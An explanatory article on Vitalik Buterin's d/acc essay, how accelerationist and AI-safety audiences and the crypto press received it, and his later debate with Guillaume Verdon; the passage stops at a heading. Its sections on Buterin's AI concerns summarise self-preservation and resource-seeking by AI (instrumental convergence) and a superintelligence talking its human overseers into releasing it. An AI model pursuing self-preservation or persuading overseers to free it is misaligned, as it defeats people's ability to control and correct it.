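# How e/acc and AI safety audiences received Vitalik Buterin's defensive accelerationism

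## What did Buterin argue in "My techno-optimism", and what dispute was he answering?

Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, is a proposal to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves and that spread power widely, while being more selective about the rest. Vitalik Buterin, a programmer and co-founder of Ethereum, one of the largest cryptocurrency networks, introduced the idea in *My techno-optimism*, an essay he published on his website on 27 November 2023. People in the technology industry were then arguing over whether to build artificial intelligence as fast as possible or to hold it back for fear of what it might do. People on both sides praised the essay, often for different reasons, and have kept arguing since about what it implies they should do.

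### Andreessen, e/acc and the firing at OpenAI

Buterin opens by responding to a manifesto published six weeks earlier by Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Netscape and of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) argues that everything good follows from growth, that technology is the only source of growth that never runs out, and that free markets are the best way to organise a technological economy. Andreessen calls the combination of technology and markets the "techno-capital machine", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Nick Land, and expects it to spiral upward for ever. He declares himself for accelerationism, by which he means deliberately pushing technological development forward, and he names no technology that ought to wait. He argues that slowing AI costs lives, and he calls deaths that a delayed AI would have prevented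 "a form of murder". He also lists "existential risk", the usual phrase for dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future, among the names for what he considers a sixty-year campaign to demoralise society.

Andreessen ends with a list of "patron saints", and the first two are @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, anonymous Twitter accounts run by founders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Nadia Asparouhova, in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, traces the movement to a May 2022 tweet in which "Beff Jezos" announced it, partly as a joke. The movement's name is a jab at effective altruism, whose followers try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and many of whom work on the risks of AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked AI companies to stop developing systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and over a thousand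 people signed, many of them AI technologists. Asparouhova sees e/acc largely as a reaction to technologists' worries of this kind about their own work. Venture capitalists and startup founders took an interest, and some added "e/acc" to their display names.

The man behind the "Beff Jezos" account is Guillaume Verdon, whom Fortune (2023) describes as a former quantum computing engineer at Google. Buterin uses only the pseudonym because Forbes did not name Verdon until a few days after the essay came out.

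E/acc founders Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, start from the claim that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture and dissipate energy. They treat life, intelligence and capitalism as successive products of that tendency. They infer that a market in which many firms try many things adapts better than any central authority, and that heavy regulation slows civilisation down by reducing the variety of things people try. They profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for life and intelligence, and some founders, including Verdon, expect minds to move into machines in order to spread to the stars. It is uncertain how many of the people who took up the label accepted all this. Bayeslord insisted that e/acc had nothing against work on making AI reliable, and Asparouhova stresses that the founders object mainly to letting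 fear guide innovation.

The dispute became front-page news ten days before Buterin published. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave en masse, and on 21 November the company agreed to take Altman back. It made his return official on 29 November (Metz 2023, *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO*). The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) explained the affair through two opposing schools of thought. One, which it said included many effective altruists, feared superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything). The other was the "accelerationists", led by the Meta researcher Yann LeCun.

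That reading of the board's motives has not held up well. In March 2024 OpenAI published the findings of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. WilmerHale concluded that the directors fired Altman because they had lost trust in him, and not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The loss of trust may still have been partly about safety. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, later testified that Altman had falsely told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. The board's motives matter little to Buterin's argument, because he wrote about the discussions that followed the firing and drew a lesson about how a small board had used its power.

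Buterin got comments on his draft from people in both camps. He thanks, among others, Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has worked on the dangers of advanced AI since 2005; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major funder of AI safety work; and Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who was then a partner at Andreessen's firm. He does not say what any of them thought of the draft, and his thanks do not imply that they agreed with it.

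### Direction as well as speed

Near the top of *My techno-optimism*, Buterin uses three drawings to compare views of humanity's past and future. In the anti-technology view, safety lies behind and dystopia ahead. In the accelerationist view, dangers lie behind and utopia ahead. In Buterin's own view, dangers also lie behind, but several paths lead forward, some good and some bad.

Buterin agrees with the accelerationists that nobody should want to return to the past, and that standing still would leave people exposed to poverty and disease. But they treat technological progress as a single path, on which people can choose only how fast to go, while he thinks there are several paths and people have to choose among them. He thinks that some technologies improve the world much more reliably than others, that some can undo the harm that others cause, and that the profit motive alone will not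 lead people to these.

Buterin begins with a case for technology that an accelerationist could accept nearly all of. He presents a chart of life expectancy over the past century, on which the two world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward appear as dips much smaller than the overall rise. He also cites falling global poverty, access to information and convenience. As an example of the harm done by hostility to growth, he recalls that the "limits to growth" thesis of the 1970s, which predicted that a rising population would exhaust the Earth's resources, helped to inspire China's one-child policy and forced sterilisations in India. He argues that even a decade of delay would do great harm, and that slowing one sector is risky because the sectors depend on each other. He writes that he departs from open enthusiasm "with a heavy heart".

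The disagreement begins with the environment, which Buterin treats as the main exception to a century of improvement. London's air pollution has fallen dramatically since the notorious smog of 1952, the ozone layer is recovering, and solar power has become cheap. He observes that one version of a civilisation's technology often causes a problem that the next version fixes, which is close to what Andreessen says about technology and nature. But Buterin credits people deliberately acting together, and denies that any "techno-capital machine" fixed these problems unaided. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol to save the ozone layer. Solar panels improved because decades of concern about climate change had led engineers to work on them and governments and companies to fund the research.

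The essay's argument depends on precedents such as solar power. If Buterin is right about them, deliberately favouring some technologies is nothing new, and d/acc only extends a practice that has already worked. His cases are well chosen but few, and in each the harm was visible and the remedy fairly well understood by the time governments acted. Buterin does not show that people can pick the right direction in advance, as his proposal requires for AI.

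### Why he treats AI as an exception

Buterin argues that AI is a new type of mind that may overtake the human one, and he compares it to humans overtaking monkeys or to the origin of life. People who dismiss fears about AI usually compare it to the printing press, the telephone and contraception, whose opponents turned out to be wrong. On Buterin's view, the good record of ordinary technology is much weaker evidence of what will happen with AI. He gives three independent reasons for concern.

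The gravest risk Buterin describes is extinction. A climate disaster, an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war would probably leave some islands of civilisation, but a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors. He relies on *instrumental convergence*, the argument that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to gather resources and protect itself, and might therefore treat humans as an obstacle. Nobody knows how to give an AI a goal of caring for people that would hold up in unexpected situations. He cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers put the chance that AI kills everyone at 5 to 10 per cent on average. He also calls the argument a speculative hypothesis with many steps, and asks readers only to worry "at least a little bit" because it has survived a decade of scrutiny.

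Buterin argued that even if humans survive superintelligent AI, the future might disappoint them. When he asked people which fictional future with superintelligent AI they would like to live in, the most common answer by far was the Culture, the interstellar society in Iain M. Banks's novels. Its humans live long, comfortable lives, but AIs called Minds run everything, and to Buterin the humans look like pets. He also doesn't believe in the alternative from *Star Trek*, where clever computers take orders from people. He compares such a computer to an adult who is legally the slave of an eight-year-old. He thinks the adult, given enough time to talk, could persuade the child to sign release papers, and that a superintelligence could do the same to us.

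Buterin's last reason is political and doesn't depend on superintelligence. Old despotisms left pockets of freedom because rulers could not be everywhere or watch everything. Modern transport made distance less of a limit, and Buterin expects AI to remove the limit on attention. If OpenAI can serve over a hundred million customers with about 500 employees, a political elite of 500 might use similar tools to run a country without anyone else's consent. Soldiers have sometimes refused to fire, and an army of robots would remove that check. A regime with enough surveillance could then stay in power forever. Readers who doubt that AI could cause human extinction can still accept this argument, and Buterin says his proposal makes sense even if the fears about AI turn out to be largely unfounded.

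### What the "d" stands for

Buterin then introduces d/acc by criticizing both camps. He shares e/acc's impatience with regulators who delay drugs and vaccines, since deaths caused by delay matter as much as deaths in failed trials. But he distrusts the movement's enthusiasm for military technology, which seems to him to assume that the strongest power, currently the United States, will always be on the right side. He also criticizes the camp worried about AI, using the OpenAI board as an example. The board was meant as a check on a dangerous company, but in practice a handful of unaccountable people acted on secret information and drove the staff to side with the chief executive. Buterin writes that too many plans to save the world give a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hope the group uses it well.

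Buterin says the "d" can mean *defence*, *decentralisation*, *democracy* or *differential*. By January 2025, he had combined them into "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", as CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin champions decentralized defense against AI risks* reported. A technology can satisfy one of these terms without satisfying the others. For example, a missile shield controlled by a single government is defensive but not decentralised. Buterin asks readers to start from defence and derives the other meanings from it.

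Buterin infers from geography that free and democratic forms of government have a better chance where defending is easy. Switzerland gives much of its power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum, and it has survived among stronger neighbours partly through good politics and partly because mountains are hard to invade. Steep terrain also helped the hill peoples of Zomia, the Southeast Asian highlands that the anthropologist James C. Scott wrote about, keep their independence. The Eurasian steppes, which were open to invaders on horseback, produced no similar societies. These are illustrations, and he does not consider the mountainous countries that turned out badly.

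Buterin argues that defensive technology reduces how often groups must decide whom to punish. His example is Gitcoin Grants, a programme he had advised that uses *quadratic funding*, a way of matching donations that gives more weight to the number of donors than to the size of their gifts. After a row over payments to Twitter influencers, he proposed that people should also be able to pay to reduce a project's share, and many participants hated the idea. He thinks this is typical of groups, which can agree on what to reward but easily slip into mob justice when deciding together whom to punish, so even democratic organisations leave punishment to a central board. Secure software reduces the need to hunt down every hacker and invade people's privacy in doing so, and fast vaccines reduce the need to pursue people who spread a disease.

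The remaining sense, *differential*, comes from effective altruism. Buterin credits its literature with the idea of differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed it long before. Buterin admits that technologies can't be sorted perfectly this way. Nuclear weapons favour attack, nuclear power favours neither side, and the balance will change over time for some inventions. But he says that "freedom" and "equality" also have unclear boundaries, and people still find them worth arguing for.

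### Four kinds of defence

Buterin divides defensive technology into the world of atoms and the world of bits, then splits each in two. He divides the world of atoms into large things and very small ones, mainly germs. He divides the world of bits by whether reasonable people can easily agree on who the attacker is.

Buterin's favourite example of large-scale physical defence is sturdy infrastructure, ahead of missile shields. He argues that most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, so tools that let a region feed and power itself would save more lives than one might expect, and they are hard to use for attack. He also includes Starlink, whose satellite internet kept Ukraine connected during the Russian invasion, and settlements on other planets, which could outlast a catastrophe on Earth.

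Buterin's most concrete proposals concern biological defence. Balvi, a fund that grew out of an accidental windfall of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu in 2021, had been paying for research on air filtering, far-ultraviolet light that kills airborne germs, cheap tests, early detection of epidemics and new vaccines, on condition that the results be open source. Buterin wants people around the world to be able to get a locally made vaccine, perhaps as a nasal spray, within a month of a pandemic's start, while cleaner indoor air slows the spread. He hopes this would make government mandates unnecessary.

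Buterin uses "cyber defence" for protection against attacks where the attacker is obvious, as when someone breaks into a computer. As evidence that security can work, he notes that anyone who hacked the owners' wallets could take hundreds of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, yet most of it has stayed put for over a decade. His main example is the *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing anything else. A person could use a digital passport to prove that they are a unique citizen of some country without disclosing which citizen. Websites could then keep out spam and fake accounts without identifying their users or relying on a large company to vouch for them.

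Misleading claims and scams are harder to defend against, because people dispute who is at fault. Buterin's model of *info defence* is Community Notes, Twitter's system for attaching corrections to posts, which picks the notes that people across the political spectrum approve instead of the most popular ones. He also likes prediction markets, where people bet on events. During the Altman affair, he found the odds more informative than separate news items. He concedes that calling some of these tools "defence" is a bit of shoehorning. For example, polling software that helps a divided community find points of agreement doesn't protect anyone from an attacker, and he suggests "democracy acceleration" as a better name for it.

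### The paths for superintelligence

Buterin says that none of this deals with superintelligent AI, which he treats as a separate problem. He considers two plans that others had proposed and finds both inadequate.

One proposal is to give the task to a single international body. Near-term versions include a "multinational AGI consortium", and a more drastic one has an AI perform a "pivotal act" that rearranges the world so that humans stay safely in charge. Buterin thinks either would amount to a minimal world government, and he sees no institution that people would trust with that power. In his own small online polls, most respondents preferred delaying AI by ten years for everyone to letting any one group monopolize it.

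Opponents of central control prefer what Buterin calls *polytheistic* AI, in which many companies and people develop many systems so that none dominates. He learned from Ethereum how much effort such a balance takes. Its community had to campaign to reduce its dependence on Prysm, one of the programs that run the network, from over 70 per cent to under 45 per cent. The campaign succeeded because people kept pushing, whereas markets left alone often drift towards monopoly. He expects balance to be harder to keep with AI, because a system that improves itself may pull so far ahead that nobody can restore it. Even if the balance held, humans might still end up as the pets of several AIs.

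Buterin instead proposes keeping humans in the process by having them merge with the machines in steps. The first step uses tools that already exist, such as drawing programs in which an artist and an AI take turns improving a picture, unlike image generators that do everything from one instruction. Later, brain-computer interfaces would cut the delay between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. Biological improvements to the brain might follow, and eventually people might upload their minds onto computers and protect themselves from physical harm by keeping backups.

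Buterin's argument for going so far rests on the premise that, unless a world government watches every small group with a few processors, somebody will eventually build a superintelligence that no team of humans working tools by hand can match. He concludes that people who want to keep some control must become faster themselves. He grants that these steps are irreversible, that they could widen the gap between the powerful and everyone else, and that reading and writing to people's minds is dangerous. For these reasons, he wants a security-minded open-source movement to lead, not proprietary companies.

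Buterin also sees a practical advantage in merging. As he hears it, the AI safety movement tells developers to stop, while e/acc tells them they are already heroes. Under d/acc, the message could be to build profitable things but choose them carefully. He then lists eight movements, including e/acc and effective altruism, and explains to each why d/acc fits its existing beliefs.

He closes by defending humanity against people who want there to be fewer humans. He says humans are the only beings he knows of that sometimes try to be good, and he calls them "the brightest star". This is his sharpest difference from the e/acc founders, although he and Verdon both foresee minds running on machines. Verdon calls attachment to the human form "anthropocentric". Buterin cares that the minds in those machines are people and that they still make the decisions.

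## How did the press and crypto commentators present the essay, and what did they get wrong?

The first summaries of Buterin's essay appeared within a day, nearly all in publications that cover cryptocurrency. By contrast, Ezra Klein had already attacked Andreessen's manifesto in the New York Times by the time Buterin replied to it, and *My techno-optimism* links to Klein's column and five other responses. Buterin's essay seems to have drawn no comparable notice from large general or political outlets in its first week, with the partial exception of Fortune.

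Roberts (2023) praised the essay on 1 December in *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*, a piece in Fortune's daily crypto newsletter. Roberts, the magazine's finance and crypto editor, admired Buterin's empathy and lack of ego, and contrasted him with Andreessen and the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who in Roberts's view hold their opponents in contempt. He quoted the passage on the OpenAI board at length and highlighted the worry that humans might end up as pets, but he never mentioned d/acc. His readers learned that Buterin was a more generous optimist than Andreessen and more careful about AI, but very little about what he wanted people to build.

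The trade press explained the term. CoinDesk's *Everyone Needs a Manifesto* (2023), a newsletter column of 28 November, credited Buterin with finding a "middleway" between techno-optimism and pessimism. The columnist liked Buterin's admission that technology can do harm and found no such admission in Andreessen, who, in the columnist's view, seemed to have forgotten about thalidomide and microplastics. Yet the column ends by joking that the two manifestos "essentially say the same thing", both repeating Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now*. That is roughly true of their case for past progress but not of the rest, as the columnist had partly conceded earlier by noting that Buterin does not think progress moves in a straight line.

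"Middleway" is a kind description, but it misrepresents Buterin's position and leaves him open to a charge of fence-sitting. He is about as hopeful as Andreessen about vaccines and solar panels, and about as frightened of superintelligence as many people who want to stop AI. Averaging those two attitudes wrongly suggests that he is mildly enthusiastic about everything.

### The extinction headlines

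Several sites led with the risk of human extinction. Early on 28 November, U.Today's *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin Says AI Could Pose "Existential Risk"* (2023) called the essay a "stark warning". The same morning, Qureshi (2023) put Buterin's phrase about AI leaving "no survivors" in the headline of an item for investors, *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Thinks If AI Turns Against Us*. Unlock Blockchain's *Vitalik Buterin Warns of AI Apocalypse* used the strongest wording, adding in its headline that AI might "obliterate humanity entirely".

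Buterin wrote that a hostile superintelligence might kill everyone, and Qureshi's quotation is accurate. But a reader who stopped at the headline would get the wrong idea of the rest of the essay. Buterin spends only a few hundred of his roughly ten thousand words on extinction. He makes his case for technology first, and after the extinction argument he calls it a "speculative hypothesis". Unlock Blockchain's article includes much of this context below the headline, including his optimism and his sympathy for e/acc.

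Some mistakes in the articles are worse because they change the argument. Buterin sets AI apart from ordinary inventions such as the printing press and the wheel. U.Today came close to giving him the view he was arguing against when it reported that he gave AI its own category because it could revolutionise society "much like the printing press or the wheel did".

Two outlets also misreported the survey of machine learning researchers. Buterin reported that the researchers, on average, put the chance of AI killing everyone at 5 to 10 per cent. Unlock Blockchain turned this into 5 to 10 per cent of participants being concerned. But if every researcher put the chance at 5 per cent, the average would be 5 per cent and all of them would have some reason for concern. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), a longer summary from 28 November, reported that a large majority of researchers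 put the chance in that range, but the average doesn't show how many of them did.

ForkLog also misrepresented instrumental convergence. It described the resources an AI would want as fossil fuels and said that humans threaten "their preservation". It changed Buterin's remark that "even Mars may not be safe" into a definite statement that Mars would become unsafe.

The essay made the extinction headline easy to write. The passage on extinction has its own heading, "Existential risk is a big deal", and a chart of how likely various well-known people think an AI catastrophe is. Its sentences are short and alarming, and the sentence about speculative hypotheses comes only after the survey figures. An editor with little time to cover a ten-thousand-word essay would naturally choose this passage.

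Still, other outlets chose differently on the same day. ForkLog, despite its errors, began with the benefits of technology and the life expectancy chart. Anderson (2023), in *Vitalik Buterin's Vision of Techno-Optimism and AI's Future*, opened with a balanced approach to benefits and risks. BeInCrypto's *Vitalik Cautions Over AI Totalitarian Future, Offers Alternative Approach* led with the political danger. That is arguably the better choice for a gloomy headline, because Buterin uses the words "my basic fear" about a small elite ruling a country through AI, not about extinction.

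Unchained, a crypto news site, made the opposite error that week. Its writer was pleased that Buterin gave "short shrift" to what the article called sci-fi fantasies of destructive AI. Buterin spends few words on extinction, but he calls it a big deal and later describes superintelligence as the elephant in the room. Crypto readers therefore got conflicting accounts within a few days, with some told that he was predicting the apocalypse and others that he had dismissed it.

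### Display names and meme coins

Part of the crypto world used d/acc mainly as a label. ChainCatcher's *Defense first, how to understand the d/acc advocated by Vitalik* (28 November 2023) reported that many well-known people had already added "d/acc" to their names on social media, among them Raj Gokal, a co-founder of the rival blockchain Solana. They were copying a habit that e/acc had made fashionable. ChainCatcher named Andreessen and Garry Tan, head of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, as the first to use the e/acc suffix, and called the suffix a "display of attitude" among technologists and investors.

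Traders reacted just as quickly. On the day of ChainCatcher's article, people launched meme coins called d/acc on both Ethereum and Solana. Meme coins are cryptocurrencies with no purpose beyond a joke or slogan, and people buy them only in the hope of reselling them for more. ChainCatcher explained that the crypto community often reads Buterin's blog as a barometer, so a new phrase in it can set off speculation. The investors' feed that carried Qureshi's item also treated the essay as a market signal. It marked the remarks on extinction as having a "negative impact" on sentiment, and the item noted that Ethereum's price was slightly down.

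Speculation resumed in August 2024, when Buterin registered the name dacc.eth on a service that gives readable names to Ethereum accounts. According to Coinlive, a meme coin based on the idea rose more than sevenfold in fifteen minutes, to a market value of about $5 million, then lost over 60 per cent of that value. The people behind the original d/acc coin had reportedly abandoned it by December 2023, within weeks of the essay. Coinlive is a weak source, and a price spike in so small a coin might reflect only a handful of traders. Still, the episode illustrates that people could bet on d/acc without having any view about defence.

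Nothing in the essay supports reading it as a signal to buy or sell. Buterin proposes no token and doesn't forecast Ethereum's price. Blockchains matter mostly to one of his four kinds of defence, and he calls them "one of many tools". He is at least as enthusiastic about clean air, vaccines and resilient supply chains.

Reading d/acc as a slogan for crypto is easier to defend, because Buterin more or less offered it as one. He tells blockchain advocates that d/acc gives them a "more modern and broader narrative" than their old talk of hyperinflation and banks. Many of his examples come from Ethereum, including Zupass, an application that lets people prove they hold a ticket without revealing who they are, and Carbonvote, which holders of Ethereum's currency used to signal their opinion on disputed changes to the network. The crypto projects he praises are working examples of d/acc, but a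 reader who already cared about crypto could easily mistake them for the whole idea.

The label also outlasted the first coins, and Ethereum conferences used it more faithfully than the coins had. In *d/acc* (2025), his restatement of the idea, Buterin describes a day of talks at Devcon, an Ethereum conference, in the autumn of 2024. The speakers worked on biology, physical infrastructure, computer security, information tools and neurotechnology, and he was struck that they seemed interested in each other's work. A later Ethereum gathering in Argentina also set aside a full day for d/acc, which ChainCatcher considered perhaps the most striking item on its agenda.

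### Is d/acc a slower e/acc?

Even sympathetic writers tended to describe d/acc as acceleration with more caution. Roberts wrote that Buterin endorsed a "foot-on-the-gas approach", especially on climate change, but with more care about AI. CryptoSlate's *Buterin sees benefit of 'uploading' minds and need for open-source innovation* called the framework "cautious yet proactive".

BeInCrypto made the most serious errors. It reported that Buterin ends by saying that there are big forks in the road and that people should "accelerate carefully and well", but no such sentence appears in the essay. It also printed a second invented quotation, about "classical-liberal governance utopias". The false ending matters more because it makes a different point from the real one, in which Buterin writes that we need to build and accelerate, and then asks what we are accelerating towards.

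Buterin's d/acc differs from e/acc in which technologies it favors, not just in how carefully it proceeds. Buterin wants new vaccines far sooner than anyone can deliver them now, but he is wary of the military technology that e/acc celebrates and of superintelligent systems acting independently. Roberts's climate change example shows the problem with treating d/acc as a slower e/acc, since Buterin's point about solar power was that people had chosen to work on it.

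ChainCatcher suggested that Buterin wants to improve existing social, economic and technological frameworks, whereas e/acc encourages complete disruption. This makes him sound like a moderate reformer. In the essay, however, he rejects a future much like the present "but with less greed and more public healthcare", and he recommends brain-computer interfaces and possibly uploaded minds. CryptoSlate wrote that Buterin values direction over magnitude, but his phrase is "not just magnitude but also direction", so he wants both.

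Buterin is partly to blame for the misreading, because he borrowed the "/acc" and told e/acc readers that d/acc is "a subspecies of e/acc" that is "much more selective". Unchained quoted this line as his general verdict and concluded that he was more clearly allied with e/acc than with effective altruism. It left out the opening words, "If you are an e/acc". The line comes from a list of eight entries that all begin this way. The list also tells solarpunks, who imagine a green and communal high-tech future, that d/acc is a subspecies of solarpunk, and libertarians that it is a subspecies of techno-libertarianism. Unchained's reading would therefore ally Buterin with any of the groups on the list.

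It is also partly fair to read d/acc as a call to slow down. Buterin writes that offence-favouring technologies "should be discouraged", and d/acc will feel like a brake to a developer working on one. BeInCrypto's summary, that d/acc speeds up some technologies and restricts or slows others, is therefore closer to the text than its quotations are. The essay is vague about how the slowing would happen, as Buterin later acknowledged. Unchained was right that the "d" does not stand for "deceleration", if that means slowing technology as a whole.

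### Which "d"?

Most of the first week's coverage gave three or four meanings for the "d" in "d/acc", but the sense of *differential* tended to get lost. Buterin used the word to mean speeding up some technologies relative to others. ForkLog rendered it as "difference". ChainCatcher listed it correctly but explained it as encouraging diversity in technology and tailoring defences to different fields.

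Leaving out the differential sense reduces d/acc to general support for security, privacy and blockchains, which few readers of a crypto site would dispute. This removes the idea that some inventions should be discouraged and the debt to effective altruism, and with them a good part of what might have interested people worried about AI.

The essay's layout made the mistake likely. The section heading gives three meanings for the "d", "Defensive (or decentralization, or differential)", and the text beneath adds a fourth, democracy. Unchained seems to have worked from the heading. It put a version of the three-part list in quotation marks as Buterin's words, then suggested that the "d" could just as easily stand for "democratic", apparently unaware that he had already listed democracy. Buterin also introduces "differential" without explaining it until after he has discussed Switzerland, the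 steppes and the dispute over Gitcoin's funding rounds.

Later uses of the term reduced the "d" to a single meaning, either defence or decentralisation. Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people found startups, created a programme called "def/acc", which fixes the "d" as defence. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, advertised the programme alongside its podcast interview with Buterin. ChainCatcher carried a translation of Buterin's 2025 essay as *Vitalik's new article*, with "Decentralized Accelerationism" in the headline, although the summary directly below listed the other senses.

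Starting from defence follows Buterin's own instruction to read the "d" that way first, but he argued in 2025 that dropping any part of the idea leaves a philosophy he rejects. Defence without decentralisation can justify central control in the name of safety, when the central authority may itself be the danger. His example is Covid, where government-funded research may have caused the pandemic and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus is airborne. Decentralisation without defence leaves attacking easy, so either catastrophe stays likely or someone eventually sets himself up as everyone's protector and never steps down.

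Buterin had in mind, for the second case, some people who call themselves d/acc but who, he noted, "helpfully describe their focus as 'OFFENSE'".

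## What did accelerationists accept in d/acc, and what did they reject?

Most accelerationists praised *My techno-optimism*, even though it responds to Andreessen and denies that markets will find the right technologies on their own. Within days Tyler Cowen, an economist whose blog many people in technology read, recommended the essay. Andreessen called it "self-recommending" and linked to the physicist Michael Nielsen's notes on it.

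We can learn little about d/acc from either endorsement. People usually call a work self-recommending when the author's name is reason enough to read it, so Andreessen was vouching for Buterin more than for any claim in the essay. Six weeks earlier, he had listed "existential risk" among the slogans of a campaign to demoralise society, yet Buterin's essay has a section headed "Existential risk is a big deal". Andreessen may have been persuaded, been generous, or just liked seeing a famous programmer use "techno-optimism" in a title, and his one word of praise is consistent with all three.

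Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly survey of AI news and worries that AI could cause human extinction, thought the "acc" and Buterin's credentials were enough to win over the accelerationists. He was not a neutral observer, and that same week he complained that e/acc accounts treated people like him as terrorists and cultists. But his explanation fits what Cowen and Andreessen did. Buterin had borrowed the movement's suffix, and he had built a financial network without asking any government's permission, which is close to an accelerationist's idea of a hero. A safety researcher who made the same argument without that suffix or record would probably have been received less warmly.

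A more charitable explanation is that most of the essay concerns vaccines, energy, privacy and secure software, and an accelerationist could sincerely agree with nearly all of that while paying little attention to the part about superintelligence.

### A poll of e/acc followers

People who called themselves e/acc did not all share the founders' philosophy. Around the time of Buterin's essay, Daniel Eth, a researcher who works on AI risk, ran a Twitter poll mainly to find out how many of them would accept human extinction if AI took humanity's place. About 11 per cent, roughly 200 votes, chose that answer, which implies about 1,800 e/acc votes in all. More than a thousand votes went to answers that rejected it.

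Readers disagreed about whether 11 per cent was a lot. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, thought 200 votes for extinction was a high number. That seems right as evidence that such people exist, since many e/acc supporters had treated the accusation as a smear. But the poll is a weak estimate of their share of the movement. Anyone with an account could vote and claim to be e/acc. The question came from someone on the other side of the argument, so some voters may have picked the worst answer to embarrass the movement. Others may have picked it as a joke, since e/acc began partly as a joke. People who do favour machine successors may also have kept quiet, so it is hard to say whether the poll overstates or understates their share.

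The poll suggests that Buterin's defence of humanity, the part of his essay furthest from Verdon's philosophy, was acceptable to most of Verdon's followers. It doesn't show that they shared Buterin's fears, because someone who votes against extinction may think it could never happen.

### February 2026: "undifferentiated" acceleration

In the essay, Buterin had told e/acc readers that d/acc was a more selective branch of their movement. He was less accommodating in February 2026, when he replied to a co-founder of Solana. He rejected "undifferentiated" acceleration and objected to treating work on AI as a single activity that people can only do more or less of. He compared this to saying that Ethereum works "in finance" or "on computing", which is accurate but leaves out that Ethereum's supporters want to push both fields in a particular direction.

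He also set two conditions for a good future with AI. First, people must keep their freedom and power, which rules out both AIs sending humanity into retirement and a group of humans using AI to gain inescapable control. Second, the world must not blow up, whether because a superintelligence turns hostile or because attack has outpaced defence.

The exchange had a commercial side, since Solana competes with Ethereum largely on speed, but the conditions are still a useful test of what accelerationists can accept. An accelerationist who fears governments can accept the half of the first condition about human tyrants. The other half, about AIs retiring humans, is harder to reconcile with the e/acc founders' indifference to whether minds are biological.

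### The debate with Verdon

Buterin and Verdon debated each other a month later on *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), a 98-minute a16z crypto podcast episode released on 25 March. Verdon was by then running Extropic, which he founded to build chips that would run AI on far less energy. Eddy Lazzarin, chief technology officer of Andreessen Horowitz's cryptocurrency arm, and Shaw Walters, founder of Eliza Labs, joined them. The venue was friendlier to Verdon than to Buterin. Andreessen's manifesto had listed Verdon's pseudonym first among its patron saints, and Lazzarin has recorded another episode for the firm called *The Case Against an AI Pause*.

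The episode's summary repeats the most common misreading of d/acc, describing it as accelerating "but carefully" and e/acc as going faster because progress is the only path forward. The summary ends with a better question, whether anyone can steer acceleration at all. Andreessen Horowitz re-released the debate to its general audience on 9 April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a title even closer to what Buterin cares about.

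*Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, a news article based on ChainCatcher's coverage, summarises Buterin's and Verdon's arguments. Buterin argued that a single company or state in control of the most advanced AI would be as dangerous as one with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and that decentralised technology could prevent such control. Verdon replied that broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than rules or system designs can concentrate it. The article mixes these arguments with its own analysis and includes almost no direct quotations, so it is better evidence for their general positions than for the details. Verdon explained his thinking at much greater length a few months later in an interview with Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, for the podcast Manifold.

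### Thermodynamics and growth

The debaters spent about twenty minutes on thermodynamics, entropy and civilisation before they reached what a16z crypto labels the core disagreement. Verdon's politics rest on this material, above all on the e/acc founders' claim that matter tends to arrange itself to capture and dissipate energy. In the Manifold interview he argues that this should produce intelligence, because anything that lasts needs free energy (energy available to do work) and must predict its changing surroundings to avoid being destroyed, so the best predictors survive. Verdon ties this tendency to the second law of thermodynamics and calls it inevitable. He concludes that we should judge a civilisation by how much free energy it captures for its upkeep and growth, which he measures on the Kardashev scale, a ranking of civilisations by energy use.

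He offers this as a replacement for the view, which he associates with effective altruism, that the good is pleasure and the absence of pain. He argues that pain is only a noisy signal of threats to our survival, and that we would do better to measure survival directly. A civilisation that maximised pleasure might end up with slot machines and drugs.

The early steps are plausible as a description of life, but the later ones go beyond what physics supports. The second law says that the entropy of an isolated system does not decrease, and wildfires and cities are both consistent with it. Many futures would use the same amount of energy, including some that Verdon would hate. He says he would rather die than live under a world government that used a single powerful AI to manipulate its population. But such a government could score well on the Kardashev scale by building fusion plants and a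 swarm of solar satellites.

Verdon answers that centralised systems stagnate, so the tyranny would eventually fall behind. That may be true, but it is a claim about institutions, and history is better evidence for it than thermodynamics. It also makes his objection to tyranny depend on whether tyranny is inefficient, when he plainly objects to it anyway. Buterin is more open about his values. He wants humans to survive and to keep deciding things, and he doesn't try to derive this from anything more basic. Verdon compares critics who find e/acc insufficiently human-centred to the people who yelled at Galileo. But Galileo was arguing about where the Earth is, and observation can't settle how much humans ought to matter to one another.

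### Can anyone steer acceleration?

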